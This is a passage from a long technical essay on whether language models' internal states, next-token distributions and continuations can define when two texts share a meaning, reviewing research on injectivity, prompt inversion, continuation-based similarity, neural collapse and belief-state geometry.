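The proof also doesn't cover activation functions that aren't real-analytic. The main example is ReLU, which is max(0, *a*) again. Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 models, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and all of them use real-analytic activations. But DeepSeek-V3 and several others on the list send each token to the few "expert" sub-networks with the highest scores. A tiny change in the weights can change which experts are selected, so these networks are not real-analytic as a whole.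 The proof as it stands doesn't cover them, though it may well be possible to extend it.

The most important exception is that computers round real numbers. Von Strauss notes that his guarantee doesn't cover training in low precision or with limits that clip large updates. When texts are long enough, rounding also forces some of them to share a vector. A final vector in Muse Glimmer has 6,656 numbers, so at 16 bits each it takes up 106,496 bits. Choosing one of 202,048 tokens takes about 17.6 bits, so beyond roughly 6,000 tokens there are more possible texts than possible vectors. Almost all of these texts are gibberish, and there is no reason to expect the ones that share a vector to have anything else in common.

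Coarser rounding makes collisions easier to find. Von Strauss compared up to 100,000 film reviews and web texts and found no collisions at full precision or when he rounded the states to 8 bits. At 4 bits he found a modest number, mostly in the deeper layers. He also proves that if the smallest distance between any two states is *m*, errors smaller than *m*/2 can't make them collide. Rounding each of *d* numbers to a grid with spacing δ moves a state by at most √*d* × δ/2, so a spacing below *m*/√*d* can't cause a collision. For Llama-3.1-8B, with *m* = 0.62 and *d* = 4,096, this limit is about 0.01.

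Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions at 4 bits, but they rounded the weights, not the states. Rounding the weights gives a slightly different network whose states can still fall anywhere, while rounding the states forces them onto a grid.

Some texts come close to colliding without any editing. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024), which predates the theorem, compares a text with the same text plus a repeat of its last token. It proves that the two final vectors get arbitrarily close as the text gets longer, provided that the influence of position fades with distance. This is compatible with injectivity, since a distance can shrink towards zero without reaching it. At the 16-bit precision that many models use, however, the two vectors can end up identical, and the model must then respond to both texts in the same way. Barbero and colleagues use this to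 explain why models have trouble counting long rows of identical symbols. A row of 1,000 ones and a row of 1,001 ones may produce the same state, even though they differ in meaning.

### Every text in a class of its own

If no two texts share a state, M(*x*) contains only *x*. "John has at least two cats" and "John has two or more cats" then differ in meaning, and so do two copies of a program if one has an extra blank line at the end. The relation is still reflexive, symmetric and transitive, but only because every text is equivalent to itself and nothing else.

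The theorem also means that the definition no longer depends on the model in any useful way. It holds for random weights as well as trained ones, so two models with the same vocabulary almost certainly sort texts into the same classes, even if one was trained on trillions of words and the other has never processed any English. What a model learns about meaning therefore doesn't affect which texts have exactly the same state.

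The 2023 definition is less vulnerable than the 2024 one because Soatto and colleagues compare only which entry in a list is the largest, and many different lists can have their largest entry in the same position. The remaining problem is deciding what the entries should stand for.

### Allowing a tolerance

Two texts can't be defined as having the same meaning whenever their states are close enough, rather than identical, because closeness isn't transitive. Suppose three texts have states at 0, 0.6 and 1.2 on a line, and the tolerance is 1. The first text would mean the same as the second, and the second the same as the third, but the first would not mean the same as the third. Nikolaou and colleagues use something like this tolerance in their tests, where they count two vectors as equal if every pair of corresponding numbers agrees to about one part in 100,000.

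One could restore transitivity by also counting texts as equivalent when a chain of matches connects them, but a long chain can connect texts with very different meanings. "The soup is at 60 degrees" may well have a state close to that of "The soup is at 59 degrees", and so on down to 5 degrees. If every neighbouring pair is within the tolerance, the sentences for 60 degrees and 5 degrees end up in the same class.

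The right size for the tolerance is also unclear. A distance of 1 is larger than the smallest gap in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B and about a ninth of the smallest gap in Phi-4-mini. Since normalisation removes a state's length, doubling every state in many models would not noticeably change the predictions. But it would double every distance, so a fixed tolerance would match fewer texts even though the model behaves the same. Comparing angles instead of distances avoids this problem, but closeness in angle isn't transitive either.

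### Rounding and clustering

Rounding does produce proper equivalence classes, since each state falls into exactly one cell of the grid. But the cells depend on where the grid starts, which the states don't determine. Rounding the three states above to the nearest whole number gives 0, 1 and 1, so the second and third texts share a meaning. Rounding down gives 0, 0 and 1, so the first and second do instead.

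Clustering uses the data to set the boundaries between groups. A common method, k-means, divides the states into a chosen number of groups so as to minimize the sum of the squared distances from each state to the centre of its group. With two groups, the states at 0, 0.6 and 1.2 can be divided in two equally good ways, with the middle one on either side. Adding a fourth text with a state at 1.3 makes it better to group the first two texts together. Whether they share a meaning then depends on an unrelated text that someone happened to include. The researcher also has to choose the number of groups, and with enough groups every text is in a group of its own again.

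### Comparing only part of the state

Another approach ignores the parts of the state unrelated to meaning, such as a record of blank lines. Two texts would then be equivalent if their states agree in certain directions or at a certain layer. This relation is transitive as long as the agreement is exact, but exact agreement is still hard to get. Even when projected onto a line chosen at random, different states almost always land on different points.

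Choosing another layer doesn't help much either, because von Strauss's result holds for each layer separately. The exception is the vector before the first layer, which depends only on the last token and, in some models, its position. Pair (a) passes the test there because both sentences end in "cats". "Nobody here has ever owned any cats" also passes, at least in models where that vector doesn't depend on position.

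A more promising approach is to look for a direction that tracks a particular distinction, such as hot versus cold, and to count two texts as equivalent when they fall on the same side of a boundary. Researchers usually find such directions by training a small classifier, called a probe, on texts that people have labelled. This may be a good way to find out what a model represents, but the people who wrote the labels decided which texts share a meaning.

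Soatto and colleagues hold that an outside party attributes meaning to text, and that for language models this party is the people who score or rank sentences. They add that two annotators can attribute contrary meanings to the same sentence. They also hold that a model that has only learned to predict the next token has no meanings yet. That claim seems too strong if the standard is what a model's states represent, but it follows from their definition, which needs someone to choose the classes.

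Some language models can reason in vectors instead of writing out their intermediate steps. Seddik and Fard (2026) make the outside criterion explicit for these vectors in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*. They argue that before the model has written anything, two inputs should share a vector if and only if the model gives the same distribution over outputs after both. They compare finished answers by what they express and ignore the wording, so "Yes. 13 is prime because no integer from 2 to 12 divides it" and "Yes, 13 has no divisors other than 1 and itself" count as the same answer to "Is 13 prime?"

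Seddik and Fard's definition relies on a function that assigns each answer its content, but nobody can compute that function for a real model. In their experiments, they replaced it with vectors from a separate text-embedding model, and one of their measures counted two answers as alike when the similarity of their vectors passed a threshold. This measure has the same problem with transitivity, now in a second model. They tested six methods for reasoning in vectors, and none had all four properties that they prove a valid set of vectors must have.

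## Do texts with the same distribution of continuations share a meaning?

Seddik and Fard judge a model's internal vectors by the answers they lead to. A simpler method is to compare the probabilities of the continuations directly, starting with the next token.

### When two states give the same prediction

Let *h* and *h′* be the final states of two texts after the last normalization, and let *W* be the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token. The tokens' scores are *Wh* and *Wh′*. Softmax ignores an amount added to every score, and taking logarithms shows that any other change affects the probabilities. So the two distributions are equal exactly when, for some number *c*,

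*W*(*h* − *h′*) = (*c*, *c*, …, *c*)

Whether this can happen for two different states depends on *W*. Suppose a state has two numbers, the vocabulary has three tokens, and the rows of *W* are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2). Adding (1, 0) to a state then adds 1 to every score. For example, the states (0, 1) and (1, 1) give the scores 0, 1, 2 and 1, 2, 3. Both sets of scores become probabilities of about 9%, 24% and 67%, so the two states can't be told apart from the output.

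Now let the rows be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If two states differ by (*a*, *b*), their scores differ by *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*. These three numbers are equal only if *a* and *b* are both zero, so different states always give different probabilities.

Large models should normally resemble this last case. Their vocabularies have many more tokens than their states have numbers, and two different states would give the same distribution only if the difference between them changed every token's score by the same amount. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, use this to recover states from probabilities. For a state with *D* numbers, they take *D* tokens and compute the logarithm of each one's probability divided by that of a reference token. The result is the state multiplied by a *D* × *D* matrix, so no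 information is lost if the matrix is invertible. The first *D* tokens in the vocabulary worked less well in practice, probably because some of their rows in *W* were almost linearly dependent, so the researchers used *D* + 100 random tokens.

Different texts almost never produce the same final state. When their final states differ, they can have the same next-token distribution only if the last normalization or the unembedding matrix happens to remove the difference, so identical distributions are rare too. Even "John has at least two cats" and "John has two or more cats" should lead to slightly different probabilities.

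A much easier test is whether two texts have the same most likely next token. "The capital of France is" and "The city with the Louvre is", pair (e), pass if "Paris" is the most likely next token after both. But this test sorts all texts into at most one class per vocabulary token, so each class contains a huge number of unrelated texts.

### What the output retains of the input

Small differences in probability can be enough to reconstruct a text. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a network to reconstruct a hidden prompt from the probabilities a language model assigns to the next token after it. The network recovered 27% of prompts to Llama-2 7B word for word, and many of its other reconstructions were close.

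They also replaced one word with a synonym in each of 100 Wikipedia texts and compared the model's predictions at various distances from the change. One of their measures was the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions P and Q, which is the average of ln(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P. It is zero only if P and Q are identical. The divergence could fall almost to zero later in the text, but the probabilities still differed when compared bit for bit. KL divergence gives most weight to likely tokens, and much of the remaining information about the original word was in the unlikely ones. This is a good reason to judge meaning by a weighted measure rather than by exact equality.

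Nazir and colleagues recovered prompts using the probabilities from several steps of the model's answer, because parts of a prompt may affect only later steps. They recovered 51% of prompts to Llama 2 Chat exactly, compared with 23% for the best earlier method based on probabilities. Other researchers try to recover prompts from the written answers alone. *PTP* (2026) defines that task as finding any prompt that leads to the observed answer, even if it isn't the original.

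### Prefixes with the same endings

Computer scientists have long grouped beginnings of strings by how they can end. A formal language is a set of strings, such as all strings of *a*s and *b*s with an even number of *a*s. Two prefixes *u* and *v* are equivalent if the same endings complete both:

*u* ~ *v* if, for every ending *t*, *ut* is in the set exactly when *vt* is

In the language of strings with an even number of *a*s, "aba" and "bb" are equivalent because both have an even number of *a*s, so any ending with an even number of *a*s completes either one. "aba" and "ab" are not equivalent, since adding "b" completes only "aba". Every prefix belongs to one of two classes, depending on whether its number of *a*s is even or odd.

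Two strings belong to the same class if they have the same possible endings. The Myhill-Nerode theorem states that a machine with finitely many states can recognize a set of strings exactly when the number of classes is finite. The smallest such machine has one state per class, so its state records only what affects the possible endings. Researchers also use these classes to test what language models have learned about games and maps.

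In a 2023 paper, Liu and colleagues score each continuation instead of classifying it as acceptable or unacceptable. The score M(*t* | *s*) is the geometric mean of the token probabilities of continuation *t* after text *s*. They define the meaning of *s* as the function that gives every possible *t* its score. If a model gave only scores of 0 or 1, these meanings would be the states of the smallest machine that accepts the same texts.

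Tai-Danae Bradley, John Terilla and Yiannis Vlassopoulos developed a related theory in 2022 using category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects through the relations between them. Liu and colleagues describe it as mapping a category of texts and their probabilities to a category of meanings. Because this construction is closely related to their own, they consider it support for their definition, though it is purely theoretical.

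Two sentences that have the same continuations at the start of a text may not be interchangeable elsewhere. A model could continue them in the same way when they stand alone but differently when they follow "Nobody believes that". Automata theory has a stricter relation, which requires the continuations to match whatever text comes before. Liu and colleagues use a version of it for single words, defining a word's meaning by the scores of whole passages that contain it.

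### Measuring the distance between two texts

To compare two texts, Liu and colleagues sample 20 continuations of up to 20 tokens from each. They score all 40 after both texts and calculate

*d*(*u*, *v*) ≈ the average of | ln M(*t* | *u*) − ln M(*t* | *v*) | over the sampled continuations *t*

In an invented example, the two texts are "The soup is hot." and "The soup is piping hot.", with one continuation from each. "Let it cool first." scores 0.30 after one text and 0.25 after the other, and "Mind your tongue." scores 0.20 and 0.22. The logarithms of these scores differ by about 0.18 for the first continuation and 0.10 for the second, so the distance, which is the average of the two differences, is about 0.14.

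"Let it cool first." scores 0.30 after the soup sentence and 0.05 after "The train was late.", while "We missed the start." scores 0.04 and 0.20. The distance between the two texts is about 1.70. It depends on the ratio between each continuation's two scores, so a continuation that is about equally unlikely after both texts adds little to it.

Using the same continuations for every pair would save computation, but when the researchers tried this with 20 continuations of randomly chosen sentences, agreement with human ratings in one test fell from 74.7 to 49.4 (100 means that people and the model rank all the pairs in the same order). The probability that a model would follow a sentence about soup with a remark about trains gives little information about the sentence's meaning.

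### Guessing which sentence entails the other

Distance is symmetric, but entailment usually isn't. "Cody, the neighbor's dog, is barking" entails "A dog is barking", but the reverse doesn't hold. Liu and colleagues try to find the direction by testing which sentence's continuations come closer to including the other's. For each continuation, they take the lower of its scores after *u* and after *v* as the overlap. If the overlap is closer to the scores after *v* than to those after *u*, they conclude that *u* entails *v*.

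Suppose one continuation scores 0.30 after *u* and 0.20 after *v*, and another scores 0.10 after *u* and 0.12 after *v*. The overlap is 0.20 for the first and 0.10 for the second. Its distance is about 0.09 from the scores after *v* and 0.20 from those after *u*, so by this test *u* entails *v*. In effect, the entailing sentence is the one after which the sampled continuations have the higher average log score.

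The reasoning is that whatever follows from "A dog is barking" also follows from the more specific sentence about Cody. If models often continue a sentence with its consequences, such as "Therefore, I can't sleep", then continuations of "A dog is barking" should fit the sentence about Cody more often than the reverse.

The prediction reverses if continuations only have to be compatible with the preceding text. The less specific sentence should then have more of them, because it rules out less. For example, "The dog's name is Spot" can follow "A dog is barking" but can hardly follow the sentence about Cody. Liu and colleagues recognize that such continuations may fit only one of the sentences, but they rely on consequences being common enough to outweigh them.

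### How well the method agreed with people

The published version of the paper, from 2024, reports these results:

| Model | Agreement with human similarity ratings (maximum 100) | Correct direction of entailment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 49.3 | 58.1% |
| GPT-2-XL | 56.5 | 60.2% |
| Falcon-7B | 65.7 | 65.7% |
| LLaMA-13B | 65.3 | 63.6% |
| LLaMA-33B | 66.6 | not reported |

The similarity column averages rank correlations on seven collections of sentence pairs. With Falcon-7B, comparing only the next-token distributions gave 22.4, so longer continuations helped a lot. SimCSE-BERT, a network trained specifically to compare sentences, reached 76.3. Larger models generally did better. These models date from 2019 to 2023, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

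The entailment results are weaker. Falcon-7B scores 65.7%, where chance is 50%. Liu and colleagues report 59.3% for a simple baseline that picks whichever order of the two sentences Falcon-7B assigns the higher probability, so the improvement is only about six points. The entailing sentence also tends to be longer in this collection, so a rule that always picks the longer sentence might do well, but the paper doesn't include it as a baseline.

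*Conjuring Semantic Similarity* (2024) later extended the same idea to images, comparing texts by the pictures that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, produces from them. Its method averaged 64.0 on the same seven collections, slightly below LLaMA-33B's 66.6.

### A short description of all continuations

The scores of all possible continuations form an infinite list, but a model may not need an infinite description of each text. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, study a table with a row for every text *h* and a column for every continuation *f*. In a simplified version, each entry is the logarithm of the probability of *f* after *h*. They ask whether short vectors φ(*h*) and ψ(*f*) exist such that

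ln P(*f* | *h*) ≈ φ(*h*) · ψ(*f*)

For single tokens, the unembedding matrix ensures something very similar, but nothing in the architecture makes this true of longer continuations.

The researchers built parts of the table from up to 10,000 text fragments on each side and approximated them with vectors of different lengths. For OLMo-7b, they tried lengths from 5 to 500. The error fell steadily as the vectors got longer, and this pattern hardly changed when the table grew. The structure was absent at the start of training and appeared early, so it depends on what the model learns.

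*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) defines the exact case, in which every row of the table is a weighted sum of the rows for a few basis texts. Golowich and colleagues found that an approximate version is enough to generate text. They wrote a prompt's row as a weighted sum of the rows for unrelated or nonsensical prompts, then produced a coherent continuation of the original prompt by querying the model only on those other prompts.

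Two texts with nearly the same φ should have nearly the same continuations. But φ may not be a list of recognizable features of meaning, since a weighted sum of nonsense prompts can replace a sensible one.

### Similar continuations without a shared meaning

A garbled string can have similar effects to a sensible prompt. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) sampled 100 answers to a prompt from a language model, then searched for a string of tokens that made those answers as probable as possible. For the prompt "Name two ways to aerate soil.", the search produced "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno".

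They also asked GPT-4 to guess the prompt from the answers, and it suggested "How can I aerate soil in my garden?" The garbled string matched the original prompt's distribution of answers more closely than GPT-4's guess did, with a KL divergence of 3.7 compared with 19.4. Across 100 prompts, their best search method produced a closer match than GPT-4 92% of the time. Many of the strings also worked on other models. For example, 75 of the 100 led Google's Gemini Pro to answers that GPT-4 rated as faithful to the original prompt.

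This doesn't show that nonsense can match a prompt's distribution of continuations better than a paraphrase does. GPT-4 was given only the answers, so its versions weren't strict paraphrases, and the one about soil leaves out the request for two ways. The garbled string isn't pure nonsense, because it keeps "aerate soil" and a trace of "ways". Its distribution also differs substantially from the original prompt's. If the divergence is in natural logarithms, a typical answer is about 40 times as probable after the original prompt as after the garbled string.

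Even so, these strings are a problem for the view that similar continuations are sufficient for shared meaning in English, because "Argaacter" and "waysierno" are not English words. They are not a problem if meaning is relative to a model, because the string and the prompt are then near-synonyms for that model. Requiring the distributions to be identical would avoid the counterexamples, but only because hardly any two texts have exactly equal distributions.

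### The same truth conditions with different continuations

Texts that share truth conditions but not continuations are easier to find. For example, "Snow is white" and its French translation will mostly have continuations in different languages. "The physician has arrived" is likely to have a more formal continuation than "The doc's here". An equation may lead to a proof, while the same fact put into words may lead to a popular science article.

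A full stop alone can change a text's distribution of continuations. "The dog ate the bone" can continue with "and", while "The dog ate the bone." is usually followed by a new sentence starting with a capital letter. Liu and colleagues therefore added a full stop to every sentence that lacked final punctuation. Without this step, Falcon-7B's average agreement with people was 60.1 instead of 65.7.

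Chaturvedi, Saha and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Semantic Faithfulness of Language Models via Input Intervention on Question Answering*, give an example that involves more than form:

- "If we do this, 2/3 of the population will be saved."
- "If we do this, 1/3 of the population will die."

They argue that the sentences have the same truth conditions, but that people would probably follow the one about saving lives by discussing how to carry out the plan, and the one about deaths by looking for alternatives. They rely on intuition here and didn't measure the continuations. The sentences also may not be equivalent, because "saved" suggests that these people would otherwise have died. But less contentious pairs, such as a glass that is half full and one that is half empty, still show that sentences with the same truth conditions can have different continuations.

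If two texts need only the same truth conditions to share a meaning, these cases refute the proposal that they must also share their continuations. A good translation shouldn't count as a change of meaning. Chaturvedi and colleagues instead see continuations as a finer kind of meaning that also covers what a sentence contributes to a conversation. This seems right for the sentences about the population, where the choice of words can affect what people decide. It is less convincing for full stops and the difference between English and French, which also change the continuations but contribute nothing comparable to a conversation.

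One way to separate these influences is to add the same words to both texts before sampling. Liu and colleagues report that the average agreement between LLaMA-13B and human ratings rose from 65.3 to 77.8 when they added "This sentence implies" after each sentence. The added words direct the continuations towards implications. But whoever chooses the words also chooses which differences between texts should count.

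### Consistent endings

Chaturvedi and colleagues also claim that meanings based on continuations can include logical consequence, if they are defined over the right set of strings. The Myhill-Nerode relation shows how this could work for truth conditions. If the formal language is the set of all consistent texts, two sentences are equivalent when the same endings are consistent with both.

If sentence A is true in some world where sentence B is false, then "It is not true that B" is a consistent ending for A but not for B, so the relation puts them in different classes. For example, "It is not true that John has at least two cats" can follow "John has at least one cat" but contradicts "John has at least two cats". If A and B are true in exactly the same worlds, the same endings are consistent with both, leaving aside pronouns and other words that depend on context. The relation therefore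 produces the same classes as the truth-conditional test, and "Snow is white" is in the same class as its French translation.

A language model doesn't provide this set of consistent texts directly. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so every ending is possible after every text, and a test based only on which endings are possible would put all texts in the same class. A probability threshold doesn't solve the problem, since a consistent ending can be very unlikely and people sometimes contradict themselves. Getting from probabilities to truth conditions requires something more, such as the assumptions about speakers in Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen's theorem on entailment.

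### Do the answers change when the facts do?

A model should respond to changes in what a text says, whatever else affects its continuations. Chaturvedi and colleagues call this semantic faithfulness. If a text supports an answer to a question, a faithful model should give that answer, and it should stop giving it when a change to the text removes that support. It should also give the same answer to two questions that are equivalent given the text.

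The researchers tested BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, three early transformers, on questions about short texts. In one story, a kitten named Cotton lives in a barn with others. XLNet correctly answered "no" to "Did she live alone?", but it still answered "no" after the researchers deleted the passage that supported that answer. The models failed in this way in about half of the cases.

In a separate test, the researchers reversed the relevant fact, for example by changing the story to say that Cotton was not white. Accuracy fell by about 20%. InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, also had trouble with both kinds of change, although it was very good at tracking which object had which property.

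These results don't establish how current models behave. BERT and RoBERTa were trained to fill in missing words, not to predict the next token. But the method is still useful because it tests whether a difference in truth conditions changes the output. Additional training on altered texts reduced the failures after deletions from about 50% to about 6%, but it didn't help with the reversed facts.

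## Does training give similar internal states to texts that are followed by similar words?

Two different texts almost never produce the same internal state, but their states can be close, and training affects which texts have similar states. During training, a program compares the model's next-token distribution with the token that comes next in a text, and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable. No labels mark which texts have the same meaning, but training may still bring the states of texts with similar meanings together if those texts tend to have similar next words.

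### Shared next words

Suppose "She poured a glass of" and "The baby drank some" both occur many times in the training text, sometimes before "milk" and sometimes before "water". For one of these contexts, let *h* be the final state and *q*(*z*) the share of occurrences in which token *z* comes next. Let P(*z*) be the probability the model gives to *z*, and *w*(*z*) the row for *z* in the unembedding matrix. The usual training loss is the average of −ln P for the tokens that actually came next. The change to *h* that reduces this loss fastest is in the direction

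the sum of (*q*(*z*) − P(*z*)) × *w*(*z*) over all tokens *z*

So the state moves towards the rows of tokens the model has underestimated and away from those it has overestimated. Early in training, the states for both contexts move towards the rows for "milk" and "water", and so towards each other. In a real network, training moves the states only indirectly, by changing the weights that produce them.

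In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) work out which states training eventually produces under idealized conditions. They assume that training can set each context's state freely, that a state has at least as many numbers as the vocabulary has tokens, and that the loss gets as low as the data allow. Two contexts with the same set of next tokens then end up with states that point in the same direction, even if the frequencies of those tokens differ between the contexts.

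Softmax is the reason the frequencies don't affect the direction. A token that never follows a context should have a probability of zero, but softmax only approaches zero as the gap between scores grows without limit. The part of the state that separates the tokens that do follow from those that don't keeps growing, while the part that encodes frequencies stays finite. If "milk" is nine times as frequent as "water", their scores only need to differ by ln 9, about 2.2. In a simplified example, two states are (*R*, 1) and (*R*, −1), where *R* grows during training. They are at right angles when *R* is 1, about 11 degrees apart when it is 10, and about 1 degree apart when it is 100.

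For contexts that share only some of their next tokens, Zhao and colleagues suggest an approximation. If *Sⱼ* and *Sₖ* are the sets of next tokens for two contexts and *V* is the size of the vocabulary, then

similarity ≈ |*Sⱼ* ∩ *Sₖ*| − |*Sⱼ*| × |*Sₖ*| / *V*

With ten tokens in the vocabulary and three possible next tokens per context, this is 2.1 if the contexts share all three, 1.1 if they share two, 0.1 if they share one and −0.9 if they share none. The researchers trained a four-layer transformer on simplified children's stories with 104 different tokens and about 400 distinct contexts. The angles between the transformer's internal states closely resembled the predicted angles.

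Large models don't meet the conditions. Muse Glimmer's vocabulary, for example, has about 30 times as many tokens as its states have numbers. Even where the result holds, two texts having the same set of next tokens is poor evidence that they mean the same thing. "The soup is hot" and "The soup is cold" can both come before "and", "but", "so" or a full stop. If their sets of next tokens are the same, their states end up pointing the same way.

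### Coarse distinctions first

The table of which tokens follow which contexts also contains broader patterns. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, extract them with singular value decomposition, which splits a table into a sum of simpler ones. Each simpler table is built from a score for every token, a score for every context and an overall weight.

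The researchers used sentences of the form "The organism that grows roots is the tulip", with different attributes and organisms. The pattern with the largest weight separated plants from animals: the scores for "apple" and "tulip" had the opposite sign to those for "dog" and "shark". The next pattern separated mammals from other animals. A calculation that replaces the usual training loss with squared error predicts that a model learns patterns with larger weights first, so it should separate plants from animals before it separates cats from trout. Some patterns don't match any category people have a word for, and the researchers found that combinations of signs across several patterns matched familiar categories better than single patterns did.

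### Tokens that appear in the same contexts

The same reasoning can be applied in reverse, to ask when two tokens get similar rows in the unembedding matrix. Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, calls these rows token embeddings and proves a theorem about them. By Bayes' rule,

P(context | token) = P(token | context) × P(context) / P(token)

A model that predicts tokens from contexts also implies how often each token appears in each context. In a softmax model, this implied distribution over contexts differs between tokens only because their embeddings differ. If "oculist" and "eye-doctor" were single tokens with the same embedding, the model would imply the same distribution over contexts for both.

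The theorem also covers the converse. If the model's predictions are perfect, two tokens have the same embedding exactly when they have the same distribution of contexts. This requires the states to vary enough in every direction in which embeddings can differ. Otherwise, two embeddings could differ without affecting any prediction.

For imperfect predictions, Wang measures the difference between two distributions of contexts by the squared Hellinger distance Γ, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no context in common. The theorem bounds it by

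√Γ ≤ √(1 − exp(−*b* × *D*)) + √(ε / *p*)

Here *D* is the squared distance between the two embeddings, *b* is a constant that depends on the model, ε is the average prediction error (a KL divergence), and *p* is the frequency of the rarer token. There is a similar lower bound. Both bounds become trivial when ε is larger than *p*, because √Γ can't exceed 1. In a vocabulary the size of Muse Glimmer's, the average token frequency is about 0.000005, so the predictions would have to be almost perfect for the theorem to constrain the embedding of a typical token.

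In a simulation with 16 groups of related tokens, groups whose contexts differed more tended to have embeddings that were farther apart (rank correlation 0.79). The theorem is a modern counterpart of the link between word2vec and co-occurrence counts, and both concern individual tokens. The theorem doesn't imply that "John has at least two cats" and "John has two or more cats" get the same state, and injectivity makes that very unlikely.

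### When almost every context is unique

Contexts can share next words in the way described above only if some contexts have more than one next word. The first few words of a text may occur many times in the training data, but a passage of a thousand words almost never occurs twice, so it almost always has only one next word. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) argue in *Structure Before Collapse* that this creates a puzzle.

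When each input has one label and all labels are equally common, theory predicts neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues described in image classifiers in 2020. All inputs with the same label end up with the same state, and the states for different labels end up equally far apart, with a cosine of −1/(*K* − 1) between any two of them when there are *K* labels. The state for pictures of cars is then as far from the state for pictures of trucks as from the state for pictures of dogs. Language models clearly represent similarities like the one between "cup" and "plate", although by the same logic the state for a passage that ends just before "cup" should be no closer to the state for one that ends before "plate" than to the state for one that ends before "democracy".

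The researchers built a small artificial language to study this. Each input has three tokens: a unique ID number, a variety of red or blue, and a variety of circle, square, triangle or star. For example, the correct next token, or label, for "768 dark-red small-circle" is "red-circle". There are 800 inputs and eight labels. Each label is a separate token, so "red-circle" is no more similar to "red-square" than to "blue-star" in the training loss.

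At each stage of training, the researchers compared how similar the model's final states were to one another with two predictions. One counts shared attributes, so two inputs score 2 if they share both colour and shape, 1 if they share one, and 0 if they share neither. The other depends only on whether the two inputs have the same label. After about 30 passes through the data, the similarities in the largest model followed the number of shared attributes. In some models the correlation with this prediction came close to 1. It then declined, and by 10,000 passes the states had moved towards being equally far apart. Both phases were clearest in the larger models, so a lack of room in the states doesn't explain the early structure.

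The two predictions overlap, since inputs with the same label score highest on both. When the researchers left out all pairs with the same label, the early similarity between inputs that shared one attribute remained. They also found the same general sequence in two more complex languages, one with a simple sentence template and one with nested phrases. In the nested language, models with narrow states kept more of the early structure.

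A simpler model helps explain the first phase. It adds up a vector for each input token, scales the sum to length 1 and predicts the label from the result. The token "dark-red" appears in inputs with all four red labels, so its vector first moves towards the average of those labels' vectors. The vector for "light-red" moves the same way, which makes the sums for all red inputs more similar. The early similarity therefore comes from words that inputs share, or that play similar roles, even though no two inputs are the same. The researchers prove that the first training step favours the shared attributes, and that training ends in equal separation if it reaches the lowest possible loss.

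The experiment shows that a model can learn similarities between inputs even when each context is unique and has only one next token. It doesn't show that large language models go through the same two phases. The toy models saw the same 800 inputs thousands of times, whereas developers usually train language models on most texts only once or a few times. Complete collapse is also geometrically impossible in a model like Muse Glimmer, because a space with 6,656 dimensions can contain at most 6,657 points that are all equally far apart, and there are far more possible next tokens than that. Large models might stay in something like the early phase, but the researchers leave training on fresh data to future work.

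### What a good predictor has to remember

The results so far concern only the next token, but a text's later continuations also matter for its meaning. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used sequences from hidden Markov models to study what a model has to remember to predict those continuations. A hidden Markov model moves between hidden states at random and emits a token with each move, and an observer sees only the tokens.

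One of their examples emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. It has three hidden states, which can be called "zero", "one" and "random" after what comes next. An observer who knows the machine but not its current state starts by giving each a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first token is a 1. The machine could have been in "one", which always emits a 1, or in "random", which does so half the time. The first is twice as likely, so there is now a 2/3 probability that the machine is about to emit a random bit and a 1/3 probability that it is about to emit a 0. In general, after a token *x*,

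new P(*s′*) ∝ the sum of old P(*s*) × P(*x*, *s′* | *s*) over all hidden states *s*

The resulting probability distribution over hidden states is called the belief state. It contains everything in the history that helps to predict the future:

| Tokens so far | Belief about the hidden state | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | certainly "random" | 50% | 100% |
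| 01101 | certainly "random" | 50% | 100% |
| 10 | "zero" or "one", 50% each | 50% | 25% |

The histories 01 and 01101 lead to the same belief state, so they have the same distribution over all continuations. The history 10 has the same next-token distribution as these two but a different distribution over longer continuations. In a machine with no redundant hidden states, grouping histories by belief state gives the same groups as grouping them by their true continuation distribution.

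A predictor that discarded the difference between 01 and 10 would predict the next token just as well, but it would do worse on the one after. There is a proof that the best possible recurrent network, which carries a single running state forward, has to keep all such differences. Shai and colleagues note that the implication for transformers is much less obvious. A transformer can look back at earlier positions, so it doesn't have to store everything at the current one.

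To test this, the researchers trained small transformers on sequences from a machine with three hidden states, whose belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. They then used linear regression to predict the belief state from the model's 64-number final state. The predictions reproduced the fractal, including on data that the regression hadn't used. The fractal emerged gradually during training and disappeared when the researchers paired the model's states with the wrong belief states.

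A second machine emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which share a next-token distribution. The researchers could recover the beliefs from all layers together, but not from the final layer or any other single layer. The distances between the recovered beliefs closely matched the distances between the true belief states (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but not those between next-token distributions (0.31). This is evidence that a model trained to predict the next token can also learn about later tokens, even when that information can't be recovered from the final layer alone.

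*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) interprets attention as the mechanism that builds up these beliefs, and describes the geometry as universal in networks of several kinds. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-picked weights that predicts the second machine's output perfectly without representing the beliefs in this linear form, so "universal" is too strong if it means unavoidable.

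Their experiments used machines with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. For natural language, they expect the belief states to need more dimensions than a model's states have, so a model could at best store a compressed version of them.

### Belief states in larger models

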